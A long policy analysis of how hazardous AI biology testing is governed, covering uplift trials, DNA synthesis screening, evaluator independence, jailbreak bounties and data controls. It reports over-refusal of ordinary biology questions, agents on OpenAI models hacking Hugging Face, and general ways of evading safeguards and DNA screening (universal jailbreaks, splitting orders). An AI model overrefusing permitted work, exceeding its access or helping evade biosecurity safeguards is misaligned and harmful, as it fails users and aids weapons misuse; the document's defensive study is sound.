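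This is a rough estimate. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more tokens, and the user generally pays for those too. At 15,000 tokens per answer, the bill would be $151, which most people who own a laptop could still afford.

A laboratory study takes much more time and resources than a software test. The 2025 trial with 153 novices took eight weeks and needed a stocked laboratory and staff to assess the samples. The engineer could run her test and get the results the same day.

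Her $16 doesn't cover the work of the experts who wrote the questions, but anyone who has the questions can repeat the test on every new model for a similar amount. A funding agency can't prevent this by refusing a grant, because nobody needs a grant to do it.

### A trial that needed no laboratory

Even a trial with human volunteers can be run without a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who could also use AI models. All eight sets of biology tasks in the trial can be done on a computer. Most of the researchers came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

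The trial had 57 participants. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without the models, which helped to separate the effect of the models from differences between people. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. Each typically did one long coding task, with or without AI.

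Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those with AI could consult several models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The table gives average scores on four of the task sets.

| Task set | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
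| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA fragment design, from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was Long-Form Virology. The organisers gave every participant in that task the key scientific paper, which probably left less for a model to add. They also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

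On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices with AI also beat experts without it, who scored 22.2%. In molecular biology, the experts still scored higher, at 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy, but this figure appears to be an odds ratio, since the interval they give for it, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio above one is always larger than the corresponding ratio of accuracies. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with AI, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. This is a large effect, although people with AI still got most answers wrong.

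Although the participants were novices in biology, some already had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts. Someone new to both biology and AI might have got less out of the models.

Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices using AI. So for many tasks, a tester can measure how well a model performs without recruiting anyone.

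Nobody in the study handled an organism, so the organisers had nothing to register with the select-agent program.

### Who could enforce an approval rule

If a new rule required approval for hazardous AI tests regardless of who paid for them, compliance would depend greatly on how testers got access to the model.

A tester can run an open-weight model offline on her own computer. The developer won't know about the test and can't stop it. Her university could discipline her for running the test at work, and a funder could put conditions in her grant. Congress could make unapproved tests illegal for everyone in the country, but police could enforce the ban only if they found out about the tests, and people abroad could still use the same model.

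The largest models need expensive hardware, which limits how many people can run them at home. But biological models can be much smaller, and the Hindustan Times reports that a relatively lightweight one can design new bacteriophages. If downloaded models required approval, almost the only people affected would therefore be those conscientious enough to apply.

When someone uses a model through an ordinary account, the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can screen requests, block answers and close the account. The terms of service are likely to be the main constraint on a tester who has no funder or employer to answer to.

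A developer could write an approval requirement into its terms of use, but it would then have to work out which users were running tests. A dangerous question from a tester looks much like the same question from someone planning misuse. Developers already have trouble separating dangerous questions from normal ones. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August 2026 cut those false blocks by about 85%, according to the Hindustan Times.

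Developers have started to vet users as well as their questions. In September, Anthropic began to give vetted life scientists more access, and OpenAI has a $50,000 bounty programme for vetted applicants who try to break its biological safeguards. These schemes amount to prior approval by the company. Researchers who test without permission risk losing their accounts, but they can switch to another company's model or download one.

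It is hard to say how well the safeguards on ordinary accounts work. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information out of the models. They describe these participants more fully as giving no indication of difficulty, so the figure could include some who had difficulty but didn't mention it. The models also date from mid-2025, before some of the newer classifiers.

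Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may deter a misuser better than a refusal, because a misuser who is refused knows to look elsewhere. If developers did this, independent testing through ordinary accounts would get much harder, because a tester who received deliberately wrong answers might conclude that a dangerous model was harmless.

Approval rules can work when a tester needs the developer to turn off a model's safeguards. Only the developer can grant that access, so it can set conditions first, much as NIH does with a grant. It could ask to see a committee's approval, keep the model on its own servers, log each run, and cut off the tester's access if she breaks the agreement.

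A public body could set similar conditions. In autumn 2026 the UK created an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Hindustan Times reports that one of the lab's aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, and that Google DeepMind hopes to give the lab trusted access to its most advanced models. The lab could require internal approval before anyone uses a model it receives, without needing legal authority over outsiders.

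But the developer's own staff don't have to ask an outsider for access, so a rule for them would have to come from the company or from the law. And this approach best controls outside groups like SecureBio, which the developer already trusts.

### What a stopped test prevents

If a committee stops a virologist from enhancing a virus, the enhanced virus may never exist. Another laboratory might still make it (two groups made airborne H5N1), or something similar might evolve naturally, but the refusal removes one place from which the virus could escape.

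A committee that stops an AI test does not change what the model can do. People with access can still ask it the same questions, and someone planning an attack has no reason to apply for permission. The refusal prevents the tester from reporting results, so the developer loses a chance to add a safeguard.

The low price of testing makes this worse, because an attacker with $16 can also run the tests and compare models. If only honest testers stop, attackers may know more about a model's dangerous abilities than the people responsible for preventing its misuse.

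A good reply to this argument is that some tests create a new danger as well as measuring an existing one. A model might be able to redesign a viral protein, but the design doesn't exist until someone asks for it. The same is true of a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, or an open-weight model that the tester has trained further.

An attacker might have produced the same outputs without the tester, so the added danger depends partly on how much work she has saved him. Asking a model 500 multiple-choice questions saves him very little. A month-long search by an agent, after which experts select the best designs, could save him a great deal. Rules on storing, deleting and publishing outputs are therefore worthwhile for tests like the second, even though the model's underlying ability stays available. When the tester uses a downloaded model, however, these rules would depend mostly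 on her cooperation.

### The step that still needs materials

Using a dangerous design requires making a physical organism or toxin, which often means buying synthetic DNA. The supplier can check the order without knowing whether the design came from an AI test, a scientific paper or an attacker's own work, so control at this stage doesn't depend on finding everyone who is running a model.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, as the security non-profit NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. The suppliers must:

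- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of genetic code;
- verify who their customers are;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force by October 2027.

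Under OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the new policy replaces, federally funded researchers were also supposed to buy only from suppliers that followed certain practices. The new policy mainly improves verification. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, so the government will no longer have to rely on companies to vouch for themselves. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called this real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

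The penalties are much the same as those in the July policy, and they leave the same gap, because privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from anyone.

This gap may matter less for DNA than for AI tests, because a supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers might find it simpler to screen every order. NTI points out that nothing requires it to do so, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Jason Gammack, a synthetic DNA executive, similarly argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order. His company already screens, so it would benefit from a rule that put the same cost on its competitors, but he is probably right about the incentive.

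Biosecurity experts have found other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told Science that people might get around the 50-nucleotide threshold by ordering shorter pieces, as 王 recounts. Gronvall was concerned that the policy applies only in the US and doesn't cover machines already in use, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but don't have to. She also noted that people can alter a microbe without synthesising its DNA from scratch, so even perfect screening would leave other methods available.

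Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American requirements to keep access to the American market. That would help with large exporters, but not with small suppliers that have no American customers.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because of newer ways to join short pieces of DNA. They also write that AI agents may defeat many current screening systems unless the makers update them. This is a significant concession because they work for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that has campaigned for screening. Tessa is Tessa Alexanian, a co-author of the 2025 *Science* paper on redesigned toxins, who has just joined Sentinel Bio to lead its DNA security programme.

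Sentinel Bio is still optimistic about screening. By 2030, it wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants companies and governments to avoid disclosures that would show an attacker which suppliers are lax. Monrad and colleagues say they would give screening lower priority if it stopped being robust. Sentinel Bio is also starting a programme on other physical steps, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens.

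Congress could close the funding gap. Senate bill S. 3741 would direct the Commerce Department to require gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer receives federal funding.

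The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also asked Congress to make screening compulsory, in an open letter described in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. This is a convenient position for AI companies, since other companies would have to do the screening, but major DNA companies have endorsed legislation too. A law aimed at businesses that ship a physical product would also be far easier to enforce than one aimed at everyone with a laptop.

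Screening will also depend on AI tests that an approval system might delay. Suppliers and NIST need results like SecureBio's on screening evasion to know what their software fails to detect.

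## What happens when the developer decides who may test its model

An outside group that wants to test a commercial model with its safeguards off must ask the developer for access. The developer can choose the testers, limit what they see and set conditions on what they publish. This gives the developer, which also sells the model, much the same powers as a biosafety committee and a journal editor combined.

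A university committee reviews a virus experiment to protect other people from it. A developer may restrict biological tests of its model for the same reason, but the restriction also protects the developer from embarrassing findings about the model. Either motive can lead the developer to refuse a test, and the person refused usually can't tell which one did.

### Conflicts of interest in universities and AI companies

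The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy requires members of the IRE and the ITPRB to have no conflicts of interest. A similar rule would prevent a developer from deciding on any test of its own model, because the developer is the subject of the test, provides the access, and sometimes pays the tester.

University review is less independent than the rule suggests. The rule concerns the members' own interests, but the university sets up the committee and receives the grant, part of which usually pays for its buildings and administration. An IRE member with no stake in a colleague's experiment still knows that a refusal could cost her employer money. She also helps the colleague write the risk-benefit assessment, so she isn't a detached reviewer.

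These conflicts lead to opposite mistakes: a university that wants grants is tempted to approve experiments it should refuse, while a company that wants to protect its product is tempted to refuse outside tests it should allow, or to allow only narrow ones. US policy discourages the university's mistake with audits and the threat of lost funding. It has no penalty for a committee that rejects a safe and useful experiment, presumably because the scientist will complain. An AI tester who is refused access can also complain, but will have no test results to show.

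Developers do have good reasons to allow outside testing. OpenAI was better off hearing about GPT-6.2's missing refusals from SecureBio before the launch than from a newspaper afterwards. Companies that want governments and customers to believe their safety reports also need someone else to check them. But a company can fix a flaw without telling the public, so it has more reason to allow testing than to allow publication of the results.

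### Who decides what an evaluator publishes

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cites two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that as recently as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, because they feared for their trade secrets. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

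Anthropic replied that this account didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it would comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

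A company's right to redact confidential information can still be broad, because the details it most wants to keep from competitors may also be the ones that show how risky its model is.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

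| Level | What the evaluator gets | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A narrowly scoped investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Highest | Employee-like access | Similar to the middle level | METR |

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

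An evaluator can accept a developer's confidential material and still publicly criticise the developer, as METR did with Anthropic in a case that wasn't about biology. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and it gave METR non-public material to check the argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) later updated the review, kept the original online and explained the differences.

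A developer can also influence an investigation in ways that are harder to see than a veto. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated how agents running on OpenAI's models came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reports that the two groups planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

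OpenAI redacted non-public information from the evaluators' report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing the company's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction. The worry was reasonable, and they were right to disclose it. But a company can get a gentler report without asking for one if evaluators worry about being invited back.

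### SecureBio's review of Anthropic's biological chapter

SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. By mid-October it was reviewing the August 2026 report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to Reuters.

Anthropic has to approve this review before SecureBio can publish it. That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, so Anthropic seems to be treating SecureBio as a new evaluator for this purpose. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once the review is finished. The timing is awkward because SecureBio will be writing about Anthropic while the company decides whether to expand SecureBio's access and rights.

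A biological chapter needs more careful handling than most because it may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. That is a good reason to let Anthropic redact particular passages, as it can at the other levels, but not to let it approve the reviewer's conclusions.

SecureBio will also be judging some of its own work if the August chapter relies on tests that the group helped develop. *SecureBio*, an online summary of the group's work on Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, says it helped develop several of the tests used to assess the model's weapons risk, including long virology tasks and a test of evading DNA screening. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but a group could meet those conditions and still have helped write the tests. Few organisations know enough about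 both viruses and language models to do the job, so some overlap is hard to avoid. A second reviewer could check the parts that SecureBio helped build.

A reviewer who reads an entire unredacted report can still miss a problem that the company's own staff overlooked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and the same setting turned off both blocking and logging.

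Anthropic published its February risk report while this gap was open, and it now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". SecureBio or anyone else could have checked all the reasoning in that report without learning about the platforms. Someone with METR's kind of access might have noticed the gap, although Anthropic's own staff had that access for eleven months without noticing it.

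Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of them came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, and a company that only wanted to hide bad news wouldn't have published any of it. But Anthropic carried out the search and the review itself, and it decided what to report.

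The developer also decides which results count as alarming. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models able to "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant uplift but don't reach the new threshold. On the face of it, those models could have reached the old threshold.

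Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses the new threshold in its list of changes since the last report, and the new wording may well describe the danger better. Still, an outside evaluator could measure a model's abilities perfectly and have no say in whether those abilities trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can appoint members of the company's board, can demand an external audit of the risk reports, but had not done so by mid-August.

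### Bounties for breaking biological safeguards

OpenAI also pays outsiders to attack its biological safeguards. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model to answer a full set of questions it should refuse. *Agent bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025) opened in July 2025 with ten questions and covered one product, ChatGPT agent. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) followed in April 2026 with five questions. It offered $25,000 for the first complete success and smaller discretionary awards for partial successes. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the scheme a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

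Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and they need an existing ChatGPT account. OpenAI chooses whom to accept. For the April bounty, it also invited biological testers it had already vetted. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in April covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

The winning prompt should clearly stay secret, but a confidentiality agreement this broad covers much more than that. A tester who reported a serious jailbreak and heard nothing for three months apparently couldn't say so, because her messages to OpenAI were confidential too. OpenAI could publish the number of successful attacks and the time it took to fix them, since neither would help an attacker much.

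Confidential review is also normal in pathogen research, and the July 2026 policy suggests non-disclosure agreements for IRE members. But the IRE has to send its findings about potential DGOF research to the funding agency, so someone outside the university sees them. In contrast, a bounty hunter reports her findings to the company whose safeguard failed, and that company can decide who else sees them.

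The payment rules also limit what anyone can learn from a bounty. OpenAI pays for successful attacks, so a specialist who tries for a month and fails gets nothing for her time. If nobody wins, the safeguards may be strong, or the best attackers may have had better-paid work. A safety report would need to include how many people tried, and for how long, before readers could take much comfort from that result. A bounty also tests only whether people can get past the model's refusals, not whether the answers they get would help anyone make a weapon.

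### Testers without an invitation

Someone who attacks the same safeguards without joining the programme may lose her account, even if she reports everything to OpenAI. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service, though meant to prevent misuse, also discourage honest safety research because researchers fear suspension or a lawsuit. They wanted AI developers to promise good-faith testers a safe harbor from both. They also wanted independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications, because a company that picks its own evaluators can leave out its critics.

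Longpre and a different group of co-authors extended the idea in their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that protect researchers legally and accept reports of a wide range of flaws, and a way to pass each report on to every company it might affect. This last measure would be useful if a jailbreak worked on several models. More recently, according to Reuters, over 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for protection from retaliation, broad access to AI companies and independent control of findings.

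The main recommendations in the 2024 and 2025 papers apply to AI systems in general, with no exception for biology. As written, they could protect someone who spent weeks getting a commercial model to produce a dangerous viral design, provided she meant well and reported it responsibly. Many biosecurity specialists would want to know who she was before she began testing.

In *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, SecureBio proposes a national standard under which unverified users don't get advanced biological capabilities by default. It makes no exception for users who say they are doing research. An unknown tester would have to be verified first or work with a model that refused most of the requests she wanted to study.

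SecureBio, however, complains that under the present arrangement access varies between developers, that companies often define the scope of the tests, and that nothing obliges them to act on the findings. It wants independent biological tests to be required for any model the US government buys or deploys. An organisation that sells or supplies such tests would benefit from that requirement, but this doesn't make the complaints wrong.

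SecureBio also proposes a "safe harbor", but for developers. A company that submitted its model for testing and dealt with the risks would get some protection from liability if the model later contributed to harm. This might persuade a hesitant company to let evaluators test its model, but it wouldn't help a researcher who had lost her account.

Although Longpre and SecureBio use the term differently, both want people outside the company to test its models and accept that someone may check who those people are. If an independent organisation did the checking, one application could give a researcher both verified access to biological capabilities and protection for her account, though Longpre and SecureBio would still disagree about people who never apply.

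For those people, a safe harbor for biology could depend on how far the tester went. Suppose she asks an ordinary commercial model a few dangerous questions, gets an answer it should have refused to give, stops, and tells the developer. She has enough for a useful report and has created little that didn't exist before, so protecting her without prior vetting seems reasonable. If she continues until she has a complete design, she adds a hazard without adding much to the report, and a developer could fairly require her to get verified before attempting that. A tester who isn't a biologist won't always be able to distinguish an answer that reveals a problem with the model from one that is itself hazardous, so the developer would need to publish examples.

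### Whether an independent body would remove the conflict

A body independent of the developers could choose the testers, hear appeals from people who were turned away, and decide on redactions. A developer could then no longer select a friendly reviewer, delay an unfavorable report, or edit a report about itself. Life-sciences oversight offers a partial precedent, since the ITPRB is supposed to write its own public report.

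But the body would still need the developer to hand over the model with its safeguards off, along with complete records. METR and Redwood got the rest of their transcripts only after noticing that they were incomplete. A public body without a legal right to the records would also have to negotiate for them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, lists independent evaluation among its four measures but doesn't say how evaluators should work. SecureBio's idea of tying evaluation to government purchases would give the body some leverage over companies that want to sell to the government.

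Officials with no commercial interest in a model can also make bad decisions, for example by acting hastily when they have no agreed tests or procedure. According to SecureBio, officials feared that people could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department has since lifted the restrictions.

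Such a body would also face a shortage of qualified people. It would often hire experts from groups like SecureBio, which tests models for OpenAI and reviews reports for Anthropic. Developers and evaluators are discussing a measure that would stop staff embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but a small biosecurity group might then depend on a single developer for most of its work, the kind of dependence Anthropic's own standard is meant to prevent.

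If each developer hired and paid its own evaluator, evaluators would know that a harsh report might lose them the next contract. Virginia is studying a scheme that could have this problem. Under a 2026 law, a state commission is examining whether expert "Independent Verification Organizations" could check systems that developers submit voluntarily and give a seal of approval to those that pass. If developers could choose among several such organisations and paid the one they chose, the organisations might compete for business by making their checks easier to pass.

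Public funding avoids dependence on developers' money, but governments may not provide enough. OpenAI and Anthropic could supply up to two-thirds of the money for the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, which may test their models. This dependence matters less if the companies can't withdraw the money after a bad result. Charities could pay for some tests without any commercial interest in the results. However, a charity founded to reduce biological risk may be more interested in alarming results than unremarkable ones, and it can't force a company to give testers access to its models.

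The best arrangement would probably be a compulsory levy on large developers, with the independent body spending the money and assigning the evaluators. A developer would pay the same amount whatever the report found, and an evaluator would have no reason to seek a particular company's favor. In the United States, this would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

Without waiting for a law, developers could take the more modest step of publishing how many outside biological tests they refused each year because of the hazard, to protect trade secrets, or because the tester wasn't qualified. A company could still give a false reason, but a tester with good credentials and a harmless stand-in organism could dispute it.

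## Proposals that borrow parts of the life-sciences system

Reviewers can assess an AI test only if they know about it, so some biosecurity researchers want to control things that are easier to find, such as the data used to train biological models and the accounts people use to get answers from AI. They adapt ideas from pathogen research, including numbered safety levels and the "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) label.

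### Restricting the data

An AI model trained on laboratory measurements of how mutations change a virus may be able to predict or design similar changes. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose restricting the most sensitive data before scientists release it. Their main argument is that computing power and coding skill are widespread, but good biological data takes money and expertise to produce, so controls on data would need to cover fewer places.

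One proposal sorts data into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs) by how much the data would probably help a model gain dual-use capabilities of concern. The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers don't correspond, so data from a biosafety level 3 laboratory could be BDL-0.

| Level | Data it covers | Access | Main added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring | None |
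| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) | Managed access | Usage logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, jumps between species and evasion of diagnostic tests, for viral families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity | Hardware security keys, hidden watermarks |
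| BDL-3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatments, for families likely to infect people | Approval of the use | A trusted research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural ones, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening | Facial recognition, a record of where the data came from |

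In a trusted research environment, researchers send their code to a secure computer system that holds the data instead of downloading the data themselves, and someone checks the results before they leave the system. Researchers already study English health records this way through OpenSAFELY, but nobody has shown that the approach works for very large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues would also keep models trained on highly hazardous data inside the system.

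That rule would help with tests that further train an open-weight biological model on human virus data to see how much dangerous ability it gains. The researcher could measure the ability inside a trusted research environment and leave the altered model there. Whoever manages the data would also learn about the test from her application, even if she had no grant or employer. Data controls wouldn't affect question benchmarks or jailbreaks, which don't need restricted data.

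The evidence that missing data weakens a model comes mostly from viral sequences. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on benchmarks about viruses. Evo 2, which had a similar gap, was poor at predicting how mutations would affect human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later retrained Evo 2, which restored some of its ability and made it better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

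These results support some control over BDL-1 data. They are weaker evidence for the strict controls at BDL-3 and BDL-4, which mainly concern functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus or its proteins do. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data matters most because it is hard to predict how a virus will behave from its genome alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without functional data. If larger models can learn enough from sequences alone, the strictest controls would apply to the wrong data.

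The proposal also covers only newly created data, so anyone could still train a model on the viral sequences already online. Pannu, another co-author, argues in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that legitimate researchers should have access to the data, but that nobody should post it where downloads can't be traced.

### Four lessons from research oversight

Bloomfield and colleagues draw four principles from the record of US research oversight, mostly from its failures:

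- **Clear rules.** Similar cases should get the same treatment. DURC policies asked scientists whether a more infectious pathogen was "reasonably anticipated", which left too much to local judgement.
- **A neutral arbiter.** NIH has overseen research that it also pays for, and has handed much of the work to committees at the institutions it funds.
- **Deadlines and appeals.** NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide. Scientists have called some decisions arbitrary, and they have almost nowhere to appeal.
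- **Rules for everyone.** NIH's biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that take its grants.

The data levels don't yet satisfy the principle of clear rules. Each of the four restricted levels covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain properties, a phrase Bloomfield and colleagues criticise in the DURC policies. They know the definitions need work, and want a new Pathogen Data Board to replace them with lists of viral families, data types and quantities that a scientist could check quickly.

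Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. A lead scientist would classify her data before collecting it, an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed date, and the board would handle the most worrying cases. If Congress doesn't act, they would accept a first version from NIH, though it would break two of their principles, because NIH funds the research and can bind only its grantees.

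They would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, so that health agencies can share it quickly. But in the first days nobody may know whether the outbreak is significant, so the exception could come too late to help.

### From a label for experiments to a rule for users

The DURC label originally applied to research projects, and Pannu and colleagues later adapted the idea to the capabilities of AI models.

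Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a benchmark from SecureBio, take this a step further and apply the label to the questions people ask. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, which the team sorted into three tiers according to who should get an answer:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Developers should remove this material from training data, and models should refuse to discuss it with anyone except specially vetted researchers who are checking that the removal worked.
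- Biomedical DURC (149 prompts) covers methods that scientists need but others could misuse, such as general techniques for engineering viruses. Models should answer verified researchers who work under institutional oversight.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, along with safe questions about risky subjects. Models should answer everyone.

A label that once led officials to review an experiment would help decide whether a model answers a user's request. One clear advantage is that this would cover people without federal grants, such as hobbyists and employees of private companies, who would have to prove their identity before getting help with virus engineering.

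It also leaves out the most useful part of the old review, in which a DURC committee considered a particular project's benefits, laboratory and precautions. A verified researcher could ask about any method in the middle tier for any project, and the developer wouldn't know whether the project was sensible. Marshall and colleagues want "institutional oversight" of these users but don't specify what the institution should check.

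BioTIER's middle tier is broader than the policy category it is named after. The 2012 policy applied to fifteen agents, so it would not have covered a general method for engineering viruses. BioTIER still makes limited use of lists. The team tagged prompts about federally regulated pathogens and toxins, so a developer could refuse to answer them even for verified researchers.

Verification is the hardest part. People share passwords and forge credentials, and some institutions supervise their staff better than others. Marshall and colleagues also point out that checking someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions. A retired engineer who tests models at home has no institution to vouch for her, so she would presumably get the same answers as the general public.

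So far the benchmark has measured only what models tell the general public, for whom refusing any prompt in the top two tiers counts as correct. Among 52 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of these prompts and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 prompts. A researcher or terrorist turned away by one company can therefore ask another company's model. The team didn't grade the answers for accuracy, so some may have been useless.

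Strict models also refused harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the prompts in the tier meant for everyone, although most of the refused questions were close to the boundary.

The boundary between what an AI model answers and what it refuses also changes. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that on October 29 Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the prompts meant for everyone, and a week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing nearly all the dangerous ones. Grok 4.7's refusal rate for dangerous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% over about a month. The government has to publish a new policy to change what its grantees must review, but a developer can change who gets an answer by adjusting a filter.

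SecureBio provides the full set of prompts only to organisations that request it and have a record in AI safety research. This protects the questions, but most virologists can't check where the middle tier begins, even though that boundary would determine what a model tells them.

### Several layers instead of one gate

The usual argument for combining data controls with user checks is that each would miss some people. In August 2026, RAND published a strategy with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, says no single measure is reliable enough alone, but several together could detect, disrupt or deter an attacker.

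The strategy focuses on disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. RAND is concerned that AI could make a weapon easier to acquire, help someone get around controls on materials, or help design something that doesn't exist in nature.

According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the nine measures have four aims: limiting access to dangerous information, keeping materials away from attackers, spotting misuse early, and deterring attacks. Guerra wants tiered access to the biological datasets that are easiest to misuse, alongside large public projects to produce data for curing diseases. RAND also counts public health preparedness as deterrence, because an attacker has less to gain if a country can contain an outbreak quickly.

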